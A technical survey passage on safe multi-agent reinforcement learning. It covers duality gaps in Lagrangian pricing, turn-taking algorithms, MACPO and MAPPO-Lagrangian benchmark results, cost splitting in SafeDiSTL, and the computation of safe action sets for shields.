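With independent choices, the expected reward is $3 - p - q + 3pq$ and the chance of an overload is $pq$. When $pq$ equals the limit of 1/2, the reward is $4.5 - p - q$, which reaches its maximum of about 3.09 at $p = q = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. This is slightly more than the reward of 3 from low/low, so $P^* \approx 3.09$.

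At price $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is

$$3 - p - q + 3pq + \lambda\big(\tfrac12 - pq\big).$$

This is linear in $p$ for fixed $q$ and in $q$ for fixed $p$, so some pair of fixed choices always attains the maximum. Low/low gives $3 + \lambda/2$ and high/high gives $4 - \lambda/2$, while the mixed pairs give less than low/low. The larger of the two values is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 3.5. So $D^* = 3.5$, and the duality gap is about 0.41.

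At a price of 1, the solutions are low/low, which stays within the limit, and high/high, which overloads the line every time. The method does not favour either. No price makes the pair that earns 3.09 a solution, because its Lagrangian is 3.09 at every price and the maximum is always at least 3.5.

Adjusting the price step by step does not help. When the price is below 1, the team does best with high/high, so the cost exceeds the limit and the price rises. When the price is above 1, the team does best with low/low, and the price falls again. The machines keep alternating between the two pairs. The overload rate meets the limit on average, but every other round breaks it. This is one reason some later work counts violations round by round, so that a safe round cannot offset an unsafe one.

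The machines could achieve the figure of 3.5 if both saw the same coin toss and ran low on heads and high on tails. They would then earn $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 3.5$ and overload the line half the time. If each machine tosses its own coin, they choose different settings half the time and earn only 2.75. A shared coin lets the machines blend joint policies as a single controller could. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that the gap is zero for correlated equilibria, in which a common signal may coordinate the agents.

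The machines can coordinate with a shared clock instead of the coin. If the game lasts two steps and the limit is one expected overload in total, they can run low at the first step and high at the second. They then earn 7, or 3.5 per step, without any randomness. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* (2025) still uses prices in games where each agent has its own limit and the other agents' actions also affect whether it is met. The agents repeatedly solve the priced game, each with its own multiplier. The alternation that makes any single round unreliable can be useful when the agents can follow a changing policy together.

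The power line is still unsafe. The solution that earns 3.09 overloads it half the time, and the chance of at least one overload in ten plays is 99.9 per cent. This results from the limit the designer chose, so even a perfect algorithm would overload the line as often.

### When the gap is zero but the method still fails

Prices alone can fail even when there is no gap. Alatur and colleagues change the reward for low/high and high/low from 2 to 3, so that the expected reward becomes $3 + pq$. The best feasible reward is then 3.5, for instance when one machine always runs high and the other does so half the time, and $D^*$ is also 3.5. But at the price of 1, the reward for running high and its cost cancel, so every joint policy is a solution, including high/high, which breaks the limit. If both machines run high half the time, they respect the limit, but this is not an equilibrium, since either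 could switch to always running high and raise the reward from 3.25 to 3.5.

They also tried both approaches on a four-by-four grid. Two robots started in one corner and headed for a target worth 10, incurring a cost of 1 whenever they shared a cell on the way. The limit on the expected cost was 0.1. One solution from the price method made the robots collide on every run. The turn-taking algorithm described below found a policy in which one robot followed a fixed path and the other crossed it one time in ten.

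The power-line game is a counterexample to a theorem in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) when agents randomise independently. Under the theorem, the duality gap is zero if each agent can keep the cost below the limit by some margin $u$, whatever the other agents' policies are. The game meets this condition with $u = 1/2$, because either machine can rule out overloads by always running low, yet its gap is 0.41. The proof relies on the distributions that joint policies produce forming a convex set. They do if the agents share a coin, but independent agents cannot produce an equal mix of low/low and high/high.

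The algorithm returns one policy drawn at random from all the training rounds. In the power-line game, about half of those rounds can end in high/high, and a machine owner who receives a policy from one of them gets an overload every time the game is played.

### What a limit of zero does

Costs in these games are never negative, so the expected total cost can be zero only if no possible run has any cost. A limit of $d = 0$ on expected total cost therefore requires perfect safety. But the usual theory assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (the Slater condition), which is impossible when the limit is zero.

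The condition matters because it bounds the price. Suppose some policy earns $V_0$ and stays below the limit by a margin $u$. At price $\lambda$, the maximum of the Lagrangian is then at least $V_0 + \lambda u$. At price 0 it is $V_{\max}$, the best reward without any limit. The price that makes the maximum lowest can therefore not exceed

$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_0}{u}.$$

In the power-line game low/low earns 3 and stays below the limit by $d$ itself, so the bound is $(4-3)/d = 1/d$:

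| Limit on the chance of overload | Best reward, independent choices | Best reward, shared coin | Upper bound on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.09 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3.01 | 100 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | none |

Feng and colleagues cap the price during learning at a multiple of $1/u$, which gives no cap when the limit is zero. A finite price may still work. Any price above 2 is enough for the power line, as with the fixed penalties in the previous section. But the margin no longer helps the designer find a price that works, and that price can be very large. If high/high overloaded the line on only one play in a thousand, the price would have to exceed 1,000 before the team preferred low/low.

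With a limit of zero, the adjustment rule can also raise the price but never lower it, because the cost is never below the limit. Machines that keep exploring will sometimes overload the line, and each overload raises the price further. Early mistakes can therefore leave the price far higher than the game requires.

### Taking turns

The algorithm of Alatur and colleagues, which they call coordinate ascent, avoids the gap by never pricing the whole game at once. Only one agent learns at a time while the others hold their policies fixed, and that agent faces a single-agent problem, for which multipliers or linear programming work. With a known model, it runs as follows:

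1. Start from a feasible joint policy.
2. Let each agent in turn compute a feasible policy that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its best one, given the others' current policies.
3. Compare how much each agent would gain. If the largest gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, that agent adopts its new policy and the others keep their old ones. Then return to step 2.
4. If no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, stop.

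Every adopted change raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential cannot rise by more than $nH$ in total, so the algorithm stops within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. At that point no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another feasible policy, so the joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. Every joint policy along the way is also feasible. This is essential because if the single-agent solver is allowed to exceed the limit even slightly, the algorithm can get stuck at an infeasible policy.

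The equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start. From low/low, neither power-line machine gains by changing, so the algorithm stops at once with a reward of 3 and no overloads. If both machines instead start by running high half the time, they earn 2.75 and overload the line on a quarter of plays. Machine 1 gains by always running high. Machine 2 would then gain by doing the same, but the limit holds it at one half. The algorithm stops with the same reward of 3 as at low/low but with an overload on half of all plays, which still meets its guarantee.

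To find a safe starting policy when there is a single cost and the model is known, the designer can ignore rewards and look for the joint policy with the lowest cost. This is an ordinary decision problem for one imaginary controller. It always has a deterministic solution, which can be split into one policy per agent. In the power-line game, low/low is such a solution. With several costs, finding a feasible starting policy can be computationally hard.

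In the grid experiment, the robots started with no collisions and ended with a collision rate close to the limit of 0.1. This is typical of average-cost limits when risk earns reward, because the learner increases its reward by taking risks up to the limit. A second experiment, in which eight agents share four options and crowding makes the system unsafe, is weaker evidence. As described, the game starts in its unsafe state with probability 0.5 and can incur a cost only in that state. The cost is at most 1, so no policy could have exceeded the limit of 0.5. According to the published version, this kind of game also may not have a potential.

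### How many samples it takes, and what safe exploration means

When the agents do not know the transition probabilities, they have to estimate them. Alatur and colleagues proved bounds for two situations, each with a single cost and known rewards and costs. With a simulator that returns a sample for any state and joint action on request, the number of samples grows at most like

$$\frac{n\,|S|\,H^8 \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^3\,\zeta^2},$$

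leaving out logarithms and a smaller term. Without such a simulator the agents can only run policies and watch what happens. If they must also explore safely, the bound becomes

$$\frac{n\,|S|^2\,H^{10} \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^5\,c^2}.$$

With a simulator, halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 8, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 256. Without one, the factors are 32 and 1,024. The bound depends on the sum of the agents' numbers of actions rather than their product, which is the main benefit of learning in turns. The number of joint states $|S|$ can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. Both experiments used known transitions, so they did not test these bounds.

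The Slater constant, $\zeta$, is the margin below the limit that every agent can guarantee whatever policies the others follow. For the power line it is 1/2. This is a demanding condition. With three machines on a line that overloads when any two run high, no machine can stop the other two from overloading it, so $\zeta$ is negative and neither bound applies. The safe version also requires each agent, whenever its turn comes, to already have a policy that stays below the limit by at least $c$, where $c$ is no larger than $\zeta$. With a limit of zero, no such margin exists. The version for known models does not need this margin, and it can handle a zero limit if a linear programme solves each agent's problem.

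"Safe exploration" here means only that, with high probability, every joint policy the agents try during learning keeps its *expected* cost within the limit. A pair of agents that explores safely in this sense may therefore overload the power line on half of all training plays.

### Learning without turns

Taking turns requires someone to decide whose turn it is, compare the gains and tell the other agents to keep their policies fixed. Jordan and colleagues point out that competitors may refuse to coordinate and that a central coordinator may require too many resources. They study independent learning, in which each agent sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

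If all agents improve at the same time, they can break the limit together. For example, either of the two machines that each run high half the time could switch to always running high without breaking the limit if the other did not change, but if both switch, the line overloads at every play.

The method of Jordan and colleagues keeps the policies from moving far in one round by adding a term to both the objective and the constraint that grows with the square of the distance from the current joint policy. This term penalizes large steps and makes each round's problem strongly convex, so it has a single solution that gradient methods can find. The agents solve the problem approximately with a switching rule that reduces the cost when it is too high and improves the reward otherwise. Under technical conditions on the constraint, the policies converge to an approximate constrained equilibrium.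 According to Feng and colleagues, the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples, the same power as for safe learning in turns, and must also start from a feasible policy.

The guarantee covers costs that all agents share. Jordan and colleagues leave the harder case, where each agent has its own cost function, to future work. They illustrate the method on a model of pollution taxes and on a market for locally produced energy. In 2025, *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* also proposed independent gradient methods for potential games with shared constraints, in a setting without random noise. Methods such as MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which use neural networks instead of tables, apply average-cost limits to much larger problems.

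### Games that only nearly have a potential

Most games have no exact potential, and checking whether a game has one can be difficult. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) relax the definition by allowing the change in $\Phi$ to differ by up to $\alpha$ from the change in an agent's value when that agent alone changes its policy. They show that every game with finitely many states and actions satisfies this for some $\alpha$, so the size of $\alpha$ matters more than whether a game qualifies.

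*Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential* (Das and Eksin, 2024) adds cost limits. If a feasible policy exists and $\Phi$ is continuous, an $\varepsilon$-approximate constrained equilibrium exists for every $\varepsilon > \alpha$. As in the algorithm of Alatur and colleagues, agents take turns updating, starting from a feasible policy, but the guarantee covers only $\varepsilon > 4\alpha$. An agent changes its policy only if its estimated gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. This estimate is the difference between two values that may each be off by $\varepsilon/8$, so the true gain exceeds $\varepsilon/4$. The potential may rise by as much as $\alpha$ less than the true gain, so every change is certain to raise it only if $\varepsilon/4 > \alpha$. Otherwise, the agents could cycle through the same policies.

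The number of rounds also grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches $4\alpha$. With two agents, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 320 rounds if the potential is exact and about 1,600 if $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.125$ the guarantee no longer holds. Das and Eksin assume that the designer knows $\alpha$ and that the game meets the Slater condition, so their guarantee doesn't cover a limit of zero either.

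Work in 2026 has gone further in removing coordination. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) describes a result from the same author's earlier paper, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), in which agents learn from one continuing run of the game, with a single sample per step and no pauses for synchronisation. The guarantee concerns Nash regret, a measure of how much an agent could still have gained by changing its policy during learning. The later paper drops the potential and instead assumes that each player's next state depends only on that player's own state and action. Its games have no cost limits. Within this line of work on approximate potentials, Etesami credits Das and Eksin with adding constraints that couple the players, but their method still needs agents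 to take turns.

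## Average-cost limits with neural networks: MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

The joints of a walking robot can take any angle within a range, so a learner cannot keep a table with one entry per state and action. Agents in such settings usually represent their policies with neural networks, whose parameters determine the probability of each action. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, proposed two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, that apply average-cost limits to teams of such agents.

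In their model, all agents share one reward, but each agent $i$ has its own cost $C_i(s, a_i)$ and its own limit $c_i$ on the expected discounted total $J_i(\pi)$. The cost depends on the state and the agent's own action, so other agents can affect it only by influencing later states. The power line example fits this model if an overload leads to a state in which both machines incur a cost.

### The theorem

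Both algorithms derive from an idealised procedure that changes policies in small steps. It relies on advantages. An agent's cost advantage $A_i(s,a_i)$ is the extra cost that it expects from action $a_i$ in state $s$, compared with acting as its current policy does. Let $L_i(\bar\pi_i)$ be the average of this advantage if the agent follows a new policy $\bar\pi_i$ in the states that the old policies visit. Gu and colleagues bound the new cost by

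$$J_i(\bar\pi) \ \le\ J_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_h D^{\max}(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $D^{\max}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies, in the state where it is largest. The agents update in random order. Each considers only policies for which the bound keeps every agent's cost within its limit, and picks the one with the largest estimated reward gain after subtracting a penalty for changing the policy.

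Under the theorem, the team's expected reward never falls between iterations, and the policy stays within every limit at each iteration. This requires a starting policy within the limits, exact advantages for every state and action, and an exact solution to each agent's problem. The reward never falls because an agent can always keep its old policy, which gains zero, so the best permitted change gains at least zero.

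The cost argument has a gap. Suppose machine 1 incurs a cost of 1 at the second step whenever machine 2 ran high at the first, whatever machine 1 did. All of machine 1's actions are then equally costly, so its advantages are zero everywhere, and so are $L_1$ and $\nu_1$. The bound therefore implies that machine 1's expected cost cannot rise, yet it rises whenever machine 2 runs high more often. The proof starts from an inequality that uses the advantage of the joint action, then replaces that advantage with the advantage of the agent's own action. This is valid if the other agents cannot influence an agent's later costs, but Gu and colleagues explicitly allow such influence, giving the example of a car that runs a red light and causes hazards for others later. In general, a small change by another agent shifts the cost in proportion to the change, while the divergence is proportional to the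 square of the change, so the bound can fail for small steps as well.

### MACPO step by step

Even a sound bound would be too strict to use. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the experiments, $\nu_i$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage. If that advantage is 1 and the cost is 1 below its limit, the other agents may move by a divergence of at most 0.000025. MACPO therefore replaces the bound with approximations:

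1. The team runs its current policies and records the results. Neural networks called critics estimate the reward and cost advantages from these records.
2. The algorithm draws a random order of agents.
3. The first agent looks for the change $x$ in its parameters that solves
$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_i - c_i) + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$
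The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of the estimated reward and cost. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the policy changes as the parameters change, and $\delta$ limits the average change over the visited states.
4. A line search tries this step and then shorter ones, until the recorded data indicate a higher reward and a cost within the limit.
5. If no step qualifies, the agent ignores reward and takes a recovery step that lowers its estimated cost. Gu and colleagues give the formula for one cost per agent.
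6. The next agent does the same, with a reward estimate that accounts for the policies already updated.

For the simulated walking robots, $\delta$ was 0.0065, about 250 times the value in the example above, and it limits only an average over states. The slopes for reward and cost are accurate only near the current parameters, and the critics add more error. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) note in *SafeDiSTL* that the practical updates have no guarantee for every run because of sampling errors, local approximations and finite line searches.

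Unlike the idealised procedure, MACPO also ignores earlier updates in the same round when it estimates an agent's effect on cost. Step 6 adjusts the reward estimate for those updates, but the cost estimate still assumes that all other agents follow their old policies. Suppose both power-line machines run high 70 per cent of the time, so the chance of an overload is 0.49, and the limit is 0.5. By this estimate, each machine can go up to about 71.4 per cent, because $0.714 \times 0.7 \approx 0.5$. After both do so, the chance is 0.51. The next round can correct such a small excess, but the more agents there are, the more of them can use the same margin.

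*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that MACPO's updates are often infeasible and that the recovery steps sometimes undo progress and waste samples.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. It extends MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams without cost limits, by subtracting a price times the cost advantage from the reward advantage:

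$$A^{\lambda}(s,a) = A(s,a) - \lambda_i\, A_i(s,a_i).$$

The agents again update in turn. Each takes five gradient steps that make actions with a high $A^{\lambda}$ more likely, and after each step it adjusts its Lagrange multiplier according to the estimated cost. The algorithm clips the objective instead of bounding the divergence, so an agent gains nothing from raising an action's probability more than 20 per cent above its previous value.

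MAPPO-Lagrangian still has the duality gap described in the previous section, and five steps may not be enough to find the right Lagrange multiplier. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can therefore stay too high early in training. They list a multiplier coefficient of 0.78 and a step size of 0.001 for adjusting it, so the starting value probably matters a good deal. Zhao and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to this coefficient and chose it separately for each category of task. They also note that nobody knows whether the algorithm has any worst-case bound on violations.

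### The first experiments

To test the algorithms, Gu and colleagues built two benchmarks from existing robot simulators, MuJoCo and Robosuite. In both, several agents control parts of the same robot or pair of robots. A four-legged "ant" with eight joints, for example, can have two agents with four joints each or four agents with two. Each unsafe step costs 1:

- The ants walk along a corridor. A step is unsafe if the robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over.
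- The "half-cheetahs", two-legged runners, share a corridor with moving bombs and must stay at least 9 metres away from them.
- Robot arms lift or stack objects without bringing the gripper within 2 centimetres of the table. In another task, two arms fit a peg into a hole without entering a marked zone around it.

The cost limits for MACPO ranged from 0.2 for the ant to 5 for the half-cheetah and 30 for the peg task. Runs lasted 1,000 steps in MuJoCo and 2,000 in Robosuite, so even the loosest limit allowed few unsafe steps. The baselines were MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, three similar algorithms that don't account for costs.

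Over five random seeds per task, both new algorithms reduced the cost to almost zero, while the baselines largely ignored the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO and beat plain MAPPO on the ant tasks, but neither new algorithm ever earned more than HAPPO. Gu and colleagues published these results as curves, without counting the rounds above the limit. Some rounds must have been above it, because the agents started with unsafe policies, although the theorem requires safe ones. Gu and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that both methods satisfy the constraints at every iteration.

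MACPO's limits have been described as "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's as "soft". In line with this description, the code page, *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, shows one demonstration of each on the same ant task and labels MACPO safe and MAPPO-Lagrangian unsafe. Later tests with more data found the opposite.

### Later tests

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, reran both algorithms on tasks in which robots earn more by moving faster but have to respect a speed constraint. The cost limit was 25 per run. In the table, rewards are fractions of MAPPO's reward and costs are multiples of the limit, so a cost above 1 breaks it:

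| Robot and number of agents | MAPPO cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 35.76 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Ant, 4 | 38.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah, 2 | 39.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| Half-cheetah, 6 | 39.23 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hopper, 3 | 22.58 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
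| Humanoid, 2 | 6.34 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Walker, 2 | 22.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.21 |

MACPO finished above the cost limit on four of the seven tasks, and MAPPO-Lagrangian on none. On six of the seven, MAPPO-Lagrangian used at most 2 per cent of the permitted cost. Its penalty on cost was apparently so high that the agents gave up reward they could have earned within the limit. Comparing their reward with MAPPO's overstates this loss, because MAPPO incurred 6 to 39 times the permitted cost.

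The best figures for costs during training come from *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), which tested the policies at intervals and recorded the highest average cost. On similar speed tasks, this was 855 for MAPPO, 79 for MACPO and 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The final costs were 525, 6.9 and 1.5, respectively. The tests turned off the randomness in the agents' actions, so these figures exclude the cost of exploration.

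Patel and Truong's own method, Co2PO, combines a penalty on cost with communication between agents. Each agent predicts whether it will soon incur a cost. When the predicted risk is high enough, it uses a shared board to post its position, its intended movement and a signal for giving way. Co2PO's best reward within the cost budget was about 7 per cent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its cost peaked at 231 during training. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a simulator but hardly on a real robot. Patel and Truong report that no method brought its cost down to the budget within the training time on a second group of tasks, where several robots navigate a shared space.

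### Cheaper updates for larger teams

MACPO's calculations become a burden as teams grow. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, its performance dropped on an ant task with six agents. Their alternative, MAFOCOPS, first ignores the network and writes the best new policy as a formula:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a) - \nu\, A_i(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

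Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and high-cost actions become less likely. The number $\nu$ sets how heavily cost counts against an action, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$, which requires only ordinary gradients.

Zhao and colleagues set the limits at half the cost that unconstrained algorithms incurred after a million samples. All three safe methods met these limits on the MuJoCo tasks, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. It also used less memory than MACPO and trained faster, especially with more agents. On two tasks with simulated robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe, and on one of them a sudden drop in its cost severely reduced its reward. Zhao and colleagues' approximate bound on violations for MAFOCOPS also substitutes an agent's own advantage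 for the joint one, so it has the same gap. The implementation also fixes $\lambda$ by trial and error and drops a term from the update of the multiplier on the cost constraint.

### Splitting a joint constraint among agents

When three robots push a heavy package into an obstacle, a shared cost does not show which robot should have acted differently. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all stop pushing. SafeDiSTL, a method by Zheng and colleagues, divides the cost among the robots according to each one's influence.

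The designer writes the constraint in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that also measures how far a run is from breaking a specification. For "the package never touches an obstacle", this margin is the smallest clearance during the run, and it is negative after a collision. The cost of a run is the depth of its worst violation. SafeDiSTL adds cost only at steps that set a new worst violation, and the amount added is the increase over the previous worst. If the violations at three successive steps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the step costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.

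The method then calculates how strongly a small change in each agent's action at that step would have altered the margin, by differentiating through the simulated physics. With $N$ agents, sensitivities $z_i$ and a charge $\Delta c$, agent $i$ receives

$$\tilde c_i = N\, \Delta c\, \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}.$$

If the penalty averages 0.2 per agent and three agents have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their penalties are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. The Lagrange multiplier is updated using the undivided cost, as in other Lagrangian methods.

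Zheng and colleagues trained each method with six random seeds. The table shows the percentage of test runs that reached the goal without any violation and, in brackets, the percentage that had no violations, whether or not they reached the goal. In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through gaps between obstacles while staying within communication range.

| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
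|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, 1 obstacle | 8.8 (10.4) | 0.0 (9.1) | 7.0 (33.4) | 35.6 (82.0) |
| Package, 2 obstacles | 2.5 (4.5) | 0.0 (8.0) | 4.5 (22.8) | 16.2 (55.4) |
| Package, 3 obstacles | 1.0 (2.6) | 0.0 (7.5) | 2.2 (21.2) | 3.5 (17.4) |
| Navigation | 0.8 (0.9) | 4.4 (31.3) | 32.8 (56.6) | 43.9 (54.7) |

SafeDiSTL reached the goal safely most often on every task, but with three obstacles it still broke the constraint in more than 80 per cent of runs. Part of its lead may come from its agents sharing one network, since those of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had separate ones. A variant that shared a network but split the cost equally is a better comparison. With one obstacle, this variant avoided violations in 74.4 per cent of runs but reached the goal safely in only 0.2 per cent, which is good evidence that splitting the cost according to influence helps on this task.

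The evidence is weaker for a third task, in which six agents control traffic into a city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as MAPPO, MACPO 47.6 per cent and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5 per cent, and all three almost eliminated overcrowding. But equal splitting with the same charges completed 78.6 per cent with hardly more overcrowding, so the gain on this task seems to come from charging only for new worst values.

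Each agent's share of the cost reflects the size of its influence but not the direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from an obstacle can be assigned as large a share as one that pushes it towards the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for differentiable physics. If the physics is not differentiable, extra simulator runs can estimate the sensitivities. The constraint still applies to the average cost over runs, and dividing that cost among the agents does not make the constraint stricter.

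### The case for these methods

Like minimax-Q, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian need no model of the game. The designer only has to recognise an unsafe step, such as a robot standing too close to a wall. In practice, the two methods also do not need a safe starting policy, whereas learning in turns with exact guarantees does.

They also handle games that are too large for tables. Each agent has its own network, so the number of networks grows linearly with the number of agents, while a table of joint actions would grow exponentially. One of Gu and colleagues' robot-arm tasks divides two arms among fourteen agents, each controlling one joint. Even with only ten torque levels per joint, a table would need a hundred trillion entries for every state.

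These methods greatly reduce harm when the average matters. On the two-agent ant, MACPO cut the cost from almost 36 times the limit to a seventh of the limit. But a limit of 25 unsafe steps per run is of little use if a single one can destroy the robot, and lowering the limit to zero removes the margin that the price method's theory relies on.

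## Computing the safe choices first, then learning among them

Before learning starts, the designer can work out which actions could lead to harm and remove them, rather than limit average harm. The agent then learns with the remaining actions. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, developed this approach for an agent in a possibly hostile environment. A specification covers the fixed rules, such as never jumping a red light. A reward covers whatever the designer cannot write down in advance, such as a human operator's preferences, and the agent learns about this reward only by acting.

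### Finding the safe set

The safe set comes from a calculation that works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every other state in which each of the agent's actions has some reply by the other player, and some chance outcome, that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds no state.

The unmarked states are the safe set. As a formula, with $U$ for the unsafe states, $a$ for the agent's action and $o$ for the other player's, the marking starts from $M_0 = U$ and continues with

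$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there are } o \text{ and } s' \in M_k \text{ with } P(s' \mid s,a,o) > 0 \,\}.$$

*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) calls the final marked set the attractor of the unsafe states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the running time grows only linearly with the size of the game. A program can achieve this by counting the actions that still look safe in each state. When it marks a state, it traces the transitions into that state backwards, removes the actions that could have led there, and marks any state whose count drops to zero.

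As an illustration, take a robot that shares a warehouse with a forklift. Only a crash is unsafe.

| State | Robot's action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | dock |
| Dock | leave | hall |
| Hall | detour | aisle |
| Hall | shortcut | ramp |
| Aisle | go on | dock, or aisle if the forklift blocks the way |
| Aisle | turn back | hall |
| Ramp | drive | dock, or corner if the robot skids (1 per cent) |
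| Ramp | brake | corner |
| Corner | left | dock, or crash if the forklift comes from the left |
| Corner | right | dock, or crash if the forklift comes from the right |

In the corner, the robot and the forklift choose their sides at the same moment. The first round marks the corner, because either action may end in a crash. The second round marks the ramp, because braking leads to the corner and driving may lead there too. The third round marks nothing new, since the robot can still take the detour from the hall, and no action in the aisle or at the dock leads to a marked state. The safe set is therefore the dock, the hall and the aisle, where the robot has to give up only the shortcut.

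Nothing bad can happen on the ramp itself, and a robot that drives up it will almost always reach the dock, but once it is on the ramp, no choice of actions can guarantee that it will avoid a crash.

The result depends on the order of moves. If the robot could see the forklift's side before choosing its own, it could always go the other way, so the corner, the ramp and the shortcut would all be safe.

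### Why the odds do not matter

The safe set does not depend on the exact skid probability, given as 1 per cent in the table. A probability of one in a million or 99 per cent would give the same set. Only a probability of zero would change it, by making the ramp safe. Similarly, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) note in *Concurrent Reachability Games* that to decide whether a player can be certain of reaching a target, it is enough to know whether each transition has probability 0, 1 or something in between. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) omits the probabilities from its games and lists only the possible transitions.

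For safety, this follows because the risk is zero exactly when every possible run is safe, as *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) also notes. Changing a positive probability to another positive value does not change which runs are possible.

The designer therefore doesn't have to measure how often the robot skids. But a zero-risk guarantee rules out rare dangers as strictly as common ones. If the robot picks its side of the corner by tossing a coin, one in 200 trips by the shortcut ends in a crash, and the calculation excludes the shortcut just as it would if every trip ended in a crash. Shields that allow a small risk use the odds to distinguish rare dangers from common ones.

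### Why randomising does not help

The coin toss is still the robot's best option in the corner. A robot that always goes left will crash if the forklift always comes from the left, while a coin toss halves the risk. The corner stays outside the safe set because some risk of a crash remains.

The same holds in any finite game, even when the players move simultaneously. A policy with zero risk can give positive probability only to actions that are safe against every reply. The agent could always take one of those actions instead, so randomising never makes an additional state safe. Outside the safe set, the agent cannot even make the risk arbitrarily small. An opponent that chooses its replies at random has at least some fixed positive chance, at every step, of moving the game to a state that the calculation marked in an earlier round. After enough such moves, the game is in an unsafe state.

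Randomising does matter for other goals. In one game that de Alfaro and colleagues describe, a player throws snowballs at one of two windows while a second player chooses which window to stand behind. A thrower with a fixed plan may miss forever, because the second player can always choose the window that isn't targeted. A thrower who tosses a coin hits with probability one half in each round and so eventually hits with probability one, although missing forever remains possible. Randomising can also reduce a risk that the agent cannot eliminate, as in the corner. However, *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) notes that players need to randomise only when they move simultaneously.

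### Permissive strategies

The calculation lists the allowed actions for each safe state. Both actions are allowed at the dock and in the aisle, but only the detour is allowed in the hall. Such a list is a permissive strategy if every way of choosing among the allowed actions satisfies the specification. Wen and colleagues also require it to include every memoryless strategy (one that depends only on the current state) that satisfies the specification. A permissive strategy is *maximally* permissive if it includes all strategies that satisfy the specification, even those that use memory.

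Safety specifications always have a maximally permissive strategy, which allows every action that is certain to keep the game inside the safe set. No strategy that guarantees safety can include any other action. An allowed action always leads to a state with at least one allowed action, so the agent can make each choice independently of the others.

Some safety rules depend on more than the current state, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds. The designer then adds the missing information to the state, here the number of seconds since the valve opened. Wen and colleagues state that the computation takes linear time if the specification restricts only the starting state and each pair of successive states. For general safety formulas in temporal logic, the worst-case time is doubly exponential.

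### Learning inside the allowed actions

Wen and colleagues then delete all other actions. Every possible run of the remaining game satisfies the specification, so the agent can concentrate on reward. It learns in this game with maximin-Q, a variant of minimax-Q for players who take turns.

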